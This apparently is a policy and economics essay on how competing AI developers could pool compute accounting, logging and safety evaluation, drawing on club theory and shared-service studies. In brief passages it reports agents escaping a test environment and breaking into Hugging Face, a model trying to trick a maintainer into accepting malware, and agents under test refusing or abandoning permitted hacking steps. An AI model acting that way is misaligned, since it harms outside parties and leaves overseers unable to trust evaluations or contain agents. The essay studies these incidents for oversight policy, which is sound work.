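# Pooling compute accounting, logging and safety evaluation across competing AI developers

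## The three services and the ways to share them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known. Each of them counts the computation it uses (compute accounting), records what its models do (logging), and tests them for dangerous behaviour (safety evaluation). Each pays for its own version of all three services, although much of the work looks alike across companies. Pooling means that several organisations get such a service from one shared provider, system or set of rules instead of each running its own.

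In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (programs built on a language model that act with little human supervision) had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon admitted to break-ins by their own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued in October that the lessons of serious incidents "should not be confined to one country or one company". How much others can learn from an incident depends on what each developer records.

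### Compute accounting

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one step of arithmetic. Developers run their models on accelerators, chips built for such arithmetic, and the staff who plan the clusters and control the budget need to know how many chips each job used and for how long. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think that frontier companies probably track compute "meticulously". They infer this from business need, because a large training run requires months of planning and reserving dedicated hardware. They expect classifying compute to be harder than totalling it, because someone has to decide whether a job counts as training, evaluation, experimentation, internal use of a finished model, or serving customers.

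The basic sum is short. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a proposal for checking how customers use exported chips, has a cloud provider multiply four numbers:

compute = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

If 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, run for 30 days at 40% of that peak, they perform about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

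Utilisation is the uncertain number in that calculation because it depends on which operations are counted. During training, chips often repeat a calculation because repeating it takes less memory than storing the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Both figures are accurate, but the lower one leaves out the repeated calculations. If a law set its threshold at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the counting rule would determine whether the run exceeded it.

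Compute accounting can also mean checking what share of a facility's total compute the declared uses can explain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes this check and treats 100% as the ideal. One method estimates the chip-hours the declared work should have taken by dividing its total operations by the number a chip could perform in an hour at an assumed utilisation. If the chips ran for ten million hours and the declared jobs explain seven million, an inspector can ask about the other three million. The paper recommends assuming high utilisation, which makes the check stricter because the declared jobs then explain fewer hours.

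A developer's compute accounts can add up correctly and still misstate what the compute was used for. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer with its own data centre that reports 80% of its compute as inference (running finished models) and 20% as training, when the whole data centre is training one model. Ordinary accounts might not reveal the lie. It matters much more to a regulator than to a finance department, because the regulator uses the same numbers to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny.

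### Logging

A log is any record that an AI system generates in use. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what a log can contain: the instructions a model received, its answers and reasoning, the tools it called, what those tools returned, and details such as timestamps and error codes. For agents, the log may also show file operations and network requests. Security staff read logs to spot misbehaviour, researchers to understand a test result, and investigators to reconstruct an incident.

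Several parties share the work of logging even without pooling. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the agent's developer responsible for building the logging system, and the organisation that deploys the agent responsible for configuring and protecting it. When many agents work together across companies, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep the logs coherent.

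Practice seems to lag well behind this. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write logs to a simple text file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The paper recommends append-only or tamper-evident storage, in which nobody can change an old entry without leaving a trace. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs from systems it classes as high-risk, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which compares legal texts and standards, finds none that defines a format for recording an agent's session.

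### Safety evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the largest developers. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sorts evaluation methods into benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks, scored so that testers can compare models), red-teaming (experts attack the model to find weaknesses) and controlled trials (one group of people attempts a risky task with the model's help and another group without it). Testers usually measure a model's full capability before the developer adds safeguards, then test again with the safeguards in place. The developer uses the results to decide whether and how to release the model.

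Dubois and colleagues describe one such test, in which checking the results was harder than running the test. They gave agents 40 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. The agents worked inside an isolated software container with a command line and a Python interpreter. Their scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read the logs, they found that some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway, so the scores probably understated what the models could do. Searching for words like "sorry" caught only some of the refusals, because models word their refusals differently. People had to read transcripts and build better detectors before anyone could trust the scores.

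A developer's internal teams and contracted outside organizations do this work. Belfield (2025) suggests in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that companies disclose which groups will test a model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

### What overlaps and what does not

Some of this work hardly depends on who does it, and some makes no sense outside one company.

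| Service | Much the same at every developer | Specific to one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Counting rule, categories of use, auditors who check the books | Cluster design, job records, actual totals |
| Logging | Field names, retention periods, tamper-evident storage, software that scans for trouble | Source code, user data, passwords and access keys, the agents' tasks |
| Safety evaluation | Test suites, secure test environments, expert red-teamers, trial designs | Unreleased models, safeguards, internal tools |

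The companies' work is similar but not interchangeable. According to the Forum's taxonomy, current evaluations differ substantially in method, purpose and vocabulary, and Dubois and colleagues find no standard approach to reading logs. Companies that want to share a test suite or a record format therefore have to pay for conversion before they save anything.

The savings also differ by service. Belfield argues that disclosure before training would cost a small fraction of what the run costs, because companies already have the dates, FLOP estimates and cluster details and would only need to write them up. If he is right, pooling compute accounting would save little money, and the reason to do it would be to make the figures comparable and believable. Pooling safety evaluation seems likely to save more, because a test environment or a team of biologists can serve many models.

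The right-hand column of the table also contains the commercially sensitive items. Chan and colleagues rate data on compute use as highly sensitive because rivals can use it to infer how large and productive a company's research is. They note that many frontier developers stopped publishing their training compute in 2024. Belfield adds that training dates can reveal release plans.

### Four depths of sharing

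Suppose an agent under test is allowed to contact only one internal server but connects to an outside address. The developer's log records the time, the model, the task, the command the agent issued, the address it reached and the reasoning it wrote just before. Staff add how they noticed the incident, how serious it was and why they think it happened. Chan and colleagues propose much the same fields for incidents in which an AI system subverts a developer's research work. Other developers could share in this record to four different degrees.

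Under a common rule, every developer records such an event in the same fields and keeps the record for the same period, but does not share it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from a research centre on AI governance, recommends a rule of this kind, in which lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve. A common rule reveals no secrets, but it doesn't help a rival with the same hole in its own test environment unless someone tells the rival about the event.

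When developers exchange information, one might tell its competitors, for example, that an agent got past a network filter by a certain route and that they should check their own filters. The developer sending the notice chooses what to leave out, probably the task, the model's name and the reasoning. The recipients have to trust that the notice is complete enough to act on, and they cannot tell how many incidents went unreported.

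A common provider sees more because it is an outside organisation that receives full logs from several developers. It stores each client's records under separate access controls and reports a strange connection only to the client concerned. It can then adjust its detection software and run the new version over everyone's logs, so rivals benefit from a record they never read. Much of the arrangement's value depends on whether the contracts allow this. The drawback is that if the provider's software misses a type of connection, it misses it for every client at once.

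A common store holds the records themselves in one place, where authorised analysts can search across them. They might find that agents from three companies contacted the same outside address in the same week, which no single company could have noticed. The store would also be a valuable target for thieves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain the whole task, the intermediate reasoning, personal data and details of access credentials. The paper also describes BlockA2A, a design that anchors records to a distributed ledger so that several organisations can verify them without a single custodian.

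Not all of these depths of sharing depend on the shallower ones. A common provider can serve clients who all use different formats, though this takes some conversion work. But a common store is nearly useless without a common rule, because analysts cannot search across fields that mean different things.

### Who could provide the service

The depth of sharing leaves open who runs the arrangement. The main candidates are these:

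- A member-owned body, which the developers set up, pay for and govern themselves. The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest existing case.
- An independent evaluator with many clients, such as METR, a non-profit that tests models from several developers.
- A government provider. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test frontier models.
- Rivals testing one another. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed in September 2026 that competing laboratories do this before each release, as Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports.
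- A cloud provider as record keeper. Companies that rent out computers already hold allocation logs and bills for each customer, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would have them report each customer's total FLOP to the US government or accredited auditors twice a year. A developer that owns its data centre escapes this check.
- Open-source tools that each developer runs separately. Inspect Scout, the free software that Dubois and colleagues use to search logs, lets companies share the cost of writing code and no data at all.

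### Where developers stood in December 2026

Common rules were the most widespread form of pooling, though they were mostly thin or unfinished. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It also lists a New York law due to take effect in January 2027 and annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028. California officials judged that the Hugging Face break-in fell below their reporting threshold, according to GovAI. Australia announced mandatory incident notification and independent evaluation on 10 November, but the announcement included no draft legislation or starting date, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a common scale for rating jailbreaks,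 which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports.

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement among its member companies to share information on threats and vulnerabilities with one another. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* includes model autonomy among the capabilities it covers, so a notice about an agent that reached the open internet would seem to fit.

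Shared evaluators are also at work. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, an arrangement known in the field as embedded evaluation. But when Britain's institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a simulated network in the summer of 2026, the model tried to trick a real software maintainer into accepting malware, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The test evidently left a route to the outside world, and an evaluator with many clients could repeat such a gap in its tests for each of them.

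No shared compute ledger or common store of logs is publicly known. Either could exist privately, but public proposals treat both as things still to be built. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues recommended that governments develop confidential reporting of compute use and subversion incidents, perhaps only as totals for the whole industry. Wong proposes a pilot that would start with agreed incident categories and work out secure exchange later. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI in late 2026 or early 2027. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) lists its tasks as benchmarks for the companies' safety commitments and help with testing before release.

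## Theory: when sharing lowers costs and when rivals agree to share

A joint body such as the planned Standards Authority saves its members money only if each member's bill falls by more than the cost of working together. Some of a provider's costs are fixed, meaning they stay the same however many clients it has. The cost of an evaluator's secure test environment is mostly fixed. Other costs are variable, such as the staff hours needed to test one more model. When more clients join, the fixed costs are spread among them and the cost per client falls, which economists call an economy of scale. An economy of scope arises when one provider can supply two services for less than two separate providers could. For example, an evaluator that already has secure access to a developer's systems might check the developer's logs on the same visit.

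Coordination costs reduce both kinds of saving, because companies that share a service have to agree on rules, write contracts, convert their records to a common format and settle disputes.

### The cheapest size for a group

Suppose n developers share one service equally. Each pays

cost per member = F/n + v + k(n − 1)/2

Here F is the fixed cost of the service, v is what each member spends regardless of what the others do, and k is the coordination cost for each pair of members. A group of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Multiplying that by k gives the group's total coordination cost, and dividing that total by n gives the last term.

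As the group grows, the first term shrinks and the last term rises. The cost per member is lowest where the two changes cancel, which happens when F/n² = k/2, or

n = √(2F/k)

The figures below are invented. They set F at $20 million and v at $5 million.

| Members | Cost per member if k = $1m | Cost per member if k = $10m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25m | $25m |
| 2 | $15.5m | $20m |
| 4 | $11.5m | $25m |
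| 6 | $10.8m | $33.3m |
| 10 | $11.5m | $52m |

With k at $1 million, the formula puts the cheapest group size at 6.3 members, or six in practice. A sixth member saves each of the other five about $0.67 million in fixed costs and adds $0.5 million in coordination costs. A seventh would save each of the others only $0.48 million and add the same $0.5 million. The exact size matters little, though, since groups of four and ten both pay $11.5 million per member, less than half the cost of going alone.

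If k is $10 million, costs per member are lowest in a group of two, where each member saves only a fifth of what it would spend alone. Members of a group of four save nothing, and members of larger groups pay more than they would alone. Sharing is cheaper only if the group has fewer than 2F/k members, so no group saves money when k is at least F.

Each member's own cost, v, affects neither result, but it limits the saving, because no group in the table could bring a member's bill below $5 million. A developer whose records need a lot of conversion has a high v and benefits less from joining.

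The formula applies to an exchange in which each member deals with every other member. With a common provider, each developer could sign a single contract with the provider and none with its rivals. If each contract cost the same however many members joined, the cost per member would keep falling as the group grew, so there would be no cheapest size. Real providers probably fall between these two cases, because each client still worries about which rivals use the same staff. The values of F and k in practice have to be estimated from statistical studies of shared services.

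### Why coordination could be expensive among AI developers

Some of the obstacles to sharing also arise in computer security, where companies have long had reason to warn one another about attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, companies fear breaking privacy law or antitrust law (the law against restricting competition), don't want to help competitors, and may keep quiet about an attack in case their sales or share price fall.

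Firms also worry about leaks from the body that collects the reports. Gal-Or and Ghose recount in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005) that in January 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services broke with CERT, a reporting centre sponsored by the US government. The company claimed CERT had passed its findings on software flaws to third parties, possibly including its competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT's documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details on a public mailing list.

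AI developers have all these worries, and their compute accounts, test schedules and logs reveal more than a report of a break-in does. In each pair of rivals, both would want to know exactly what the other could see, and lawyers would have to write those terms into a contract. Differences in method also add to k, because two developers that define a "training run" or a "critical incident" differently must agree on a definition before they can compare anything.

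The three services probably differ in k as much as in F. Adopting a common rule for counting compute doesn't by itself require members to reveal anything, so k is mostly the cost of negotiating the rule. A common store of logs would need the most trust, and its k could easily exceed what the members save.

### Clubs and the power to exclude

Economists used to sort goods into two extreme types: private goods, such as a sandwich, which serve one person at a time, and pure public goods, which serve everyone at once and which nobody can keep others from enjoying. *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (Buchanan, 1965) covers the goods in between, which are best shared by more than one person but only a limited number. Its example is a swimming pool that no one values enough to buy alone. Each new member lowers everyone's share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. Members should admit newcomers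 until, for each member, the harm from one more person's crowding equals the saving from the lower fee.

Buchanan therefore treats group size as something members choose, along with how much of the good to provide. The best size also depends on income. He observes that middle- and low-income communities organise shared swimming facilities, while rich ones have private pools. The same may hold for AI developers. A company with billions in revenue may prefer its own evaluation team, available whenever it wants, even if a shared team would be cheaper. A small developer has more reason to share a team.

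Crowding at a shared evaluator would mean queues. If three developers plan releases in the same month, they all need the same biologists and secure rooms. Log-scanning software has almost no crowding, since one developer's copy doesn't slow another's, so a much larger group of developers could share it.

A club also needs a cheap way to keep out those who don't pay. A shared evaluator can do this by contract, testing only its clients' models and sending each report only to the client concerned. The operator of a common log store can give passwords only to members. Non-members are harder to exclude once the knowledge spreads. Anyone can run a published test suite, and a warning that agents can bypass a certain network filter is short enough to pass on in conversation.

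Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that when nobody can be excluded from the benefits of a safety measure, the developer bears the cost while everyone benefits, including competitors that spent nothing. Each company then has a reason to wait for others to act, and too little is spent on safety overall. They also describe an exception, which the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, where one participant gains so much from the good that it pays for it whatever the others do. They apply the idea to powerful states, but it could also explain why a large developer or a government would fund testing tools that others can use for free.

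So when a club publishes its most useful findings, developers outside it become safer too, but companies have less reason to join and pay than if the club kept the findings to members.

### Free riding on a partner's security

Even a closed club has trouble if its members can take more than they give. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, work this out for two firms that each want to protect a set of data. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and shares some fraction of what it learns. Its own spending lowers its chance of a breach, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and so does the information it receives. It tries to minimise

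expected cost = chance of a breach × loss from a breach + own spending

Gordon and colleagues deliberately leave out any gain one firm might make from the other's misfortune, so the problem they find arises even between firms that wish each other no harm.

In the simplest case, a dollar's worth of information from a partner replaces a dollar of a firm's own spending. As an invented example, if two firms would each spend $10 million alone and they agree to share half of what they learn, each can spend $6.67 million and receive information worth $3.33 million from the other. Both firms are then as secure as before and spend a third less.

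If the first firm stops sharing while the second continues, the second receives nothing and goes back to spending $10 million. Half the value of that spending, $5 million, still reaches the first firm, which can cut its own spending to $5 million. Breaking the agreement therefore saves the first firm $1.67 million a year. The second firm has the same incentive to stop sharing. Gordon and colleagues prove that if firms may choose how much to share, the only outcome in which no firm can gain by changing its own choice is one where no firm shares anything.

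Even if an outside body forced both firms to share, each would still spend too little on security, because it ignores how its spending benefits its partner. Sharing can also make a firm less secure. In one numerical example, a firm that starts to receive information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits, because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk. In another example, sharing makes the firm more secure. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, so a developer could rationally use a shared evaluator to cut its safety budget and leave the public worse off.

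Gordon and colleagues analyse a remedy that charges each member for the other members' actual losses, minus a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if everyone behaved ideally. Each firm then cares about its partner's breaches as much as its own. But the body that sets the charges would have to know each member's likely losses and how well that member's spending works, which is implausible for a new technology. They also suggest fees that vary with how much a member shares, subsidised insurance and regulation.

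Their firms make the choice only once. Frontier developers deal with one another for years, so a company that stops sending warnings may stop receiving them. That threat works only if the others can tell who is withholding warnings. With incident notices they often can't, since a silent member may have had no incidents. Auditors and embedded evaluators could also help here by confirming that a silent member has nothing to report.

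### When competition encourages sharing

Adding customers and prices to the problem can reverse the result. Gal-Or and Ghose model competing firms that first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Sharing hurts a firm if news of its breaches leaks and frightens its customers. But sharing also makes the rival's product safer, which brings the rival more customers and lets it charge more. The first firm can then raise its own price too. Sharing therefore helps both firms avoid a price war, which gives each a reason to do it.

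Under these assumptions, sharing by one firm encourages the other to share and to invest more. Firms share more when they are larger and when customers can switch more easily between their products. Neither firm shares everything, because the damage from leaks grows faster as a firm reveals more.

The firms in Gal-Or and Ghose's model always share something because the model assumes that the first small amount of sharing brings in more than it costs in leaks. If shared information lowered the partner's sales instead of raising them, neither firm would share at all. Which case fits AI probably depends on how customers react to an accident. If a break-in by one company's agents makes businesses wary of all agents, every developer gains when its rivals prevent break-ins, but a developer may profit from keeping a useful warning to itself if businesses would simply switch to another supplier.

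In a second version of the model, security costs rise with sales. Firms then have less reason to share, because shared information makes each unit cheaper for the rival to supply and lets the rival cut its prices. Log monitoring costs rise this way because a developer with more users has more activity to check, but testing an AI model before release costs roughly the same however many customers it later attracts. The theory therefore suggests that rivals would agree to pool tests more readily than monitoring tools, if the work is otherwise equally sensitive.

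In the main version of Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms share less than would maximise their joint profits, and even the profit-maximising amount is less than would be best for firms and customers together. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore want governments to encourage coordination on security. But they warn that customers would lose if members also used the arrangement to fix prices, so the law would have to allow security coordination while forbidding price fixing.

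### When everyone relies on the same evaluator

The cost formula leaves out the quality of the work. Suppose a single shared evaluator misses a certain dangerous fault 20% of the time. Two equally accurate evaluators testing the same model would both miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04) if their errors were independent.

If instead each developer has its own evaluator and gets no second opinion, each faces a 20% risk of missing a fault with or without pooling, but pooling makes the failures coincide more often. When five developers have the same fault, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases with independent evaluators and once in five with a shared one. With separate evaluators, at least one developer will usually find the fault and could warn the others, which is one reason to combine separate testing with an exchange of warnings.

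Real evaluators don't make independent errors. When each misses a fault with probability p and their errors have a correlation r between 0 and 1, the chance that both miss it is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p at 20% and r at 0.5, both evaluators miss the same 12% of faults. The second evaluator misses 60% of the faults that the first one missed, so it adds much less than it seems to. At r = 1 it adds nothing. Errors become correlated when evaluators use the same test suites or software, or people with the same training. For example, two evaluators who both searched for words like "sorry", a method that fell short for Dubois and colleagues, would underestimate the same agents.

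Correlated errors weaken the case for keeping evaluators separate, because companies may be paying for several teams that make the same mistakes. A shared evaluator with a larger budget might also miss fewer faults. In the example, it would have to cut its miss rate from 20% to 4% to match two independent evaluators, but only to 12% to match two whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

A group could also spend part of its savings on a second evaluator to check the first one's findings. With the invented figures from the table, six developers that share one evaluator pay $10.8 million each. Adding a second at the same full cost would bring that to $21.7 million each, still less than the $25 million that each would spend alone on a single private evaluator. The second evaluator would need its own methods and staff to be worth the money. It should also have its own test environment, because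 a gap like the one in the British institute's simulated network would affect both evaluators if they shared an environment.

### When shared rules hurt smaller rivals

A large developer might support a common rule because the rule is harder on its competitors. Critics of the largest AI companies often suspect this. The theory comes from Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can weaken its competitors by cutting its own prices until they give up, but it loses money while it waits. It can instead raise their costs, which can be profitable even if they all stay in the market, because a competitor with high costs is easier to compete against. An article hosted by the Cato Institute adds that the rivals cut their output immediately and that the extra cost can fall on them disproportionately.

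The tactic can be profitable even when it raises the large company's own costs. According to *Raising rivals fixed costs*, a later study of the theory, this happens if the extra demand the company gains outweighs the rise in its average cost. Consumers and small rivals may gain or lose. In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) ask separately whether rivals' costs rise and whether the company then gains the power to raise its prices. They also consider efficiency as a possible justification. A critic in Regulation (1987) replied that existing antitrust doctrine handled such arrangements reasonably well and that the proposed reforms would create more problems than they solved.

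Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rule requires every developer to run an evaluation that costs $25 million a year. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 25% for one with $100 million. If both can join a group of six that shares an evaluator, the small company's bill falls to $10.8 million, or about 11% of its revenue. The small company is then much better off than if it had to comply alone, but still worse off than if there were no rule.

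Whether the arrangement hurts the small company therefore depends partly on what evaluations it would have paid for anyway. If its customers or insurers already demand an outside evaluation, the shared provider makes it cheaper. Otherwise, the rule adds a new cost, which the provider only reduces. A rule that applies only above a certain level of capability or compute would spare many small developers, but not one that trains a very capable model.

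How members split the fixed cost has a limited effect on the small company's total costs. Suppose the other five members each have $10 billion in revenue and the group divides the $20 million fixed cost in proportion to revenue. The small company's share falls from $3.3 million to about $40,000, but its total is still $7.5 million because it must also pay for its own work and coordination. Simpler paperwork and ready-made contracts would help it more than a further cut in its share.

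Admission to the group matters far more. With k at $1 million, six members would each pay about $24,000 more a year if they admitted a seventh. The newcomer would save $14.1 million and could compensate all six for about $143,000, so a group that still refused it would need a reason other than cost. With k at $10 million, two members that admit a third lose $3.3 million between them, exactly what the newcomer gains, so a refusal may be innocent. A regulator who suspects exclusion would therefore want to know how much trust and legal work each new member requires, and whether the rejected company can satisfy the rule with an evaluator of its own choosing.

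## Statistical studies of shared services and industry self-regulation

Nobody seems to have published estimates for AI developers of the fixed and coordination costs in the cost formula. The best measurements of the savings from sharing services come from local government, because hundreds of councils do similar jobs, publish their accounts and differ in how much they share with their neighbours.

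*The effect of shared service centers on administrative intensity* (Elston and Dixon, 2017) lists forecasts that shared offices for work such as payroll, accounts and personnel would save 25–40% in British central government and 30% in Australia's federal government. Consultants thought US federal agencies could save up to $47 billion of the $125 billion they spend on back offices each year. Elston and Dixon found only one sizeable survey of results, by Schwarz (2014), which covered 72 American public service organisations. On average, these organisations had expected to save 11% but reported saving 3.5%, and half reported no saving or higher costs. The 3.5% figure may be too high, because managers of the shared offices reported larger savings than their customers did, and Schwarz's sample included too few customers.

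### Twelve services in New York

For *It depends on what you share*, Aldag, Warner and Bel (2019) surveyed the 1,607 local governments in New York State outside New York City in 2013, and 58% replied. They asked officials which services their governments shared, then matched the answers to cost records for twelve services from 1996 to 2016. Their regression compares the costs of governments that shared a service with the costs of those that provided it alone, controlling for population, density and whether the place was a city.

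| Service | Cost for governments that shared, compared with those that did not | Sharing governments that reported a saving |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 77% lower | 57% |
| Libraries | 45% lower | 47% |
| Solid waste | 30% lower | 70% |
| Sewers | 28% lower | 45% |
| Roads and highways | 12% lower | 72% |
| Fire, ambulance, water, youth recreation, economic development | No clear difference | 39–55% |
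| Planning and zoning | 55% higher | 58% |
| Services for the elderly | 110% higher | 36% |

The middle column converts the published regression coefficients from logarithms into percentages. It doesn't agree well with the right-hand column. Most governments that shared planning and zoning believed they had saved money, yet they spent more on it than governments that planned alone. Sharing could have saved money and still raised spending if it led small towns to do planning they would otherwise have skipped. New York encourages small towns to share planning for that reason, and 63% of the governments that shared it reported better quality.

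Aldag and colleagues expected savings in six services that need specialised staff or equipment with some capacity to spare, and found them in all but water. But some of the savings are too large to come from economies of scale. In the same regression, a place with twice the population spends about 95% more on police, so a bigger force is hardly any cheaper per resident. Neighbouring forces also tend to share detectives and dispatchers while keeping their own patrols. Places that share police probably differ from the others in ways the regression leaves out, such as how large a force they want. Part of the saving on libraries is a cost shifted to the state, which subsidises the regional library systems.

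Doubling the population raises the cost of fire services by only about 45%, so sharing them should save a lot, but governments that shared fire services did not spend clearly less. They usually help each other at major fires while each keeps its own fire service. This may well make everyone safer, but it doesn't reduce fixed costs. The large savings come when partners give up separate facilities. A single wastewater plant, shared by the city of Long Beach and Nassau County, accounted for 62% of all the savings projected in New York's sharing plans for 2016.

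The survey recorded which governments were sharing services in 2013 but not when they began. The average arrangement was already 15 to 34 years old, depending on the service, so the study compares governments that shared with those that did not and cannot track one government before and after it started. The savings on solid waste and sewers were no longer statistically significant when Aldag and colleagues controlled for the number of services each government provided. Of the remaining savings, on police, libraries and roads, the 12% saving on roads is the most credible.

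### Offices and tax collection in England

Back-office work is the closest local-government equivalent to record-keeping and compliance at an AI company. Elston and Dixon studied 317 of England's 353 councils between 2008 and 2016, a period of deep budget cuts in which about three-quarters of councils shared at least one office function. They measured administrative intensity, the proportion of a council's spending that goes to support work such as finance, personnel, law and computing. They also scored each council on how many administrative tasks it shared and with how many partners, giving less weight to loose arrangements such as a single shared employee.

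Councils that shared a lot did no better at cutting administrative intensity than councils that shared nothing. Elston and Dixon found the same when they separated staff costs from other costs, looked at each type of council alone, or replaced the sharing score with a yes-or-no measure. In their estimates, more sharing was associated with slightly higher costs, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Austerity in English local government*, a later summary of this research, reports one significant difference. Sharing professional services, which depend more on skilled labour than on machines, was associated with slightly higher administrative intensity.

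The data do not show how much of each task a council handed over, so the study could have missed small savings. But it would probably have detected a saving of 25–40% if councils had handed over most of the work.

Tax collection makes a clearer test because the law specifies the task in detail and councils report its cost separately. *Should Councils Collaborate?* (Dixon and Elston, 2018) compared 44 district councils that shared tax collection with 157 that did not. Across all English councils, the cost per home fell by more than 6% a year in real terms between 2008 and 2016, or nearly 40% in total. It fell just as fast in the districts that collected their own taxes. A council that began sharing in 2010 and looked only at its own accounts could therefore have mistaken this general fall in costs for a large saving from the partnership.

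Sharing also had no noticeable effect on tax collection. Districts that shared services collected 97.6% of the tax due in 2016 and the others collected 98.0%, but the change in collection rates since 2009 did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Dixon and Elston argue that sharing a service saves money only if the service has economies of scale, coordination costs less than those economies save, and reorganising does not delay the benefit for too long. They think English tax collection fails the first condition. Dutch research they cite found that savings from scale run out at about 30,000 properties. The average English district has more than 45,000 homes, so most councils had already passed that size before they joined forces.

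The cost formula counts only yearly costs, so it leaves out the third condition. In the invented example of six developers sharing one evaluator, each saves $14.2 million a year compared with working alone. If each first had to spend $40 million adapting its systems, it would take almost three years to break even.

### Small towns and single managers

*Does Inter-Municipal Cooperation Really Reduce Delivery Costs?* (Bel and Sebő, 2019) combines 111 estimates from 18 statistical studies of cooperation between municipalities. Bel and Sebő found 29 such studies and kept the 18 that measured costs in comparable ways. Nine of the 18 found savings, seven found mixed or insignificant results, and two found that cooperation raised costs.

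The evidence that sharing saves money comes mostly from household waste. Twelve of the 18 studies dealt only with that service, and they include eight of the nine that found savings. Of the six studies on other services or on several at once, only one, on unions of Italian municipalities, found savings throughout. Waste collection needs lorries and landfill sites, which a small town can't fully use on its own.

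Bel and Sebő then used a meta-regression, which treats each estimate as a data point, to look for features of the studies that went with better or worse results. Cooperation did better where municipalities were small and where they delegated the service to a higher tier of government, such as the Spanish county councils that run waste collection for many towns. In a joint company, several owners have to supervise one manager, and each can leave the supervising to the others. When a higher tier of government runs the service, the manager has one supervisor, and towns can still withdraw if they are unhappy.

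Two Norwegian studies fit this explanation. A study of waste collection found that the inefficiency from dispersed ownership outweighed the municipalities' gains from scale. A study of fire services found that costs were lower under simple contracts between municipalities, but that the savings shrank as the number of partners grew, as the formula's coordination term predicts.

The result on delegation appears to rest on only five studies, from Spain, Italy and France. The meta-regression measures how clearly each estimate differs from zero, not how large the saving is, so it gives no average saving that could be applied to AI developers. Bel and Sebő found signs that studies with favourable results were more likely to appear in their sample, but their conclusions about size and delegation held after a correction for this. Their sample also includes an earlier analysis of the 2013 New York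 survey, so it isn't fully independent of Aldag and colleagues' work.

### Britain's shared service centres

British central government tried sharing on a much larger scale through its Next Generation Shared Services programme, which set up two centres to handle office work for up to 14 departments and their agencies. *Shared service centres* (2016), a report by the National Audit Office, the government's independent auditor, found that the programme had cost about £94 million and saved about £90 million in its first two and a half years.

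The centres were meant to save £128 million a year, according to UK Parliament, which blames part of the shortfall on departments that did not move their work to them. At that rate, they would have saved £320 million in two and a half years, although no programme saves at its full rate from the first day. Public Finance's *Whitehall shared service centres not value for money, says NAO* (2016) puts spending to date at almost two-thirds of £159 million in costs. Dunton's *National Audit Office slams Cabinet Office over shared services “failure”* (2016) reports that the government still expected to save £484 million by 2023–24. That forecast deserves less weight than the auditor's figures because the government had already missed an earlier one.

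Adapting the departments' systems was the hardest part. The saving depended on everyone using the same software in the same way. Of 26 organisations that planned to move to a single platform by April 2016, two had done so, and neither met its original date. The two centres had 888 outstanding change requests. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, said that technology had moved on significantly during the delays and that success would require departments to be more flexible.

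An earlier audit, the National Audit Office's *Efficiency and reform in government corporate functions through shared service centres*, concluded that government had raised the cost of its first shared services by tailoring them so closely to individual departments. These departments had the same employer and did not compete for customers. AI developers would have to agree on a common platform without a cabinet above them, and each would be reluctant to tell the others why it needed an exception.

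### Responsible Care and the pace of improvement

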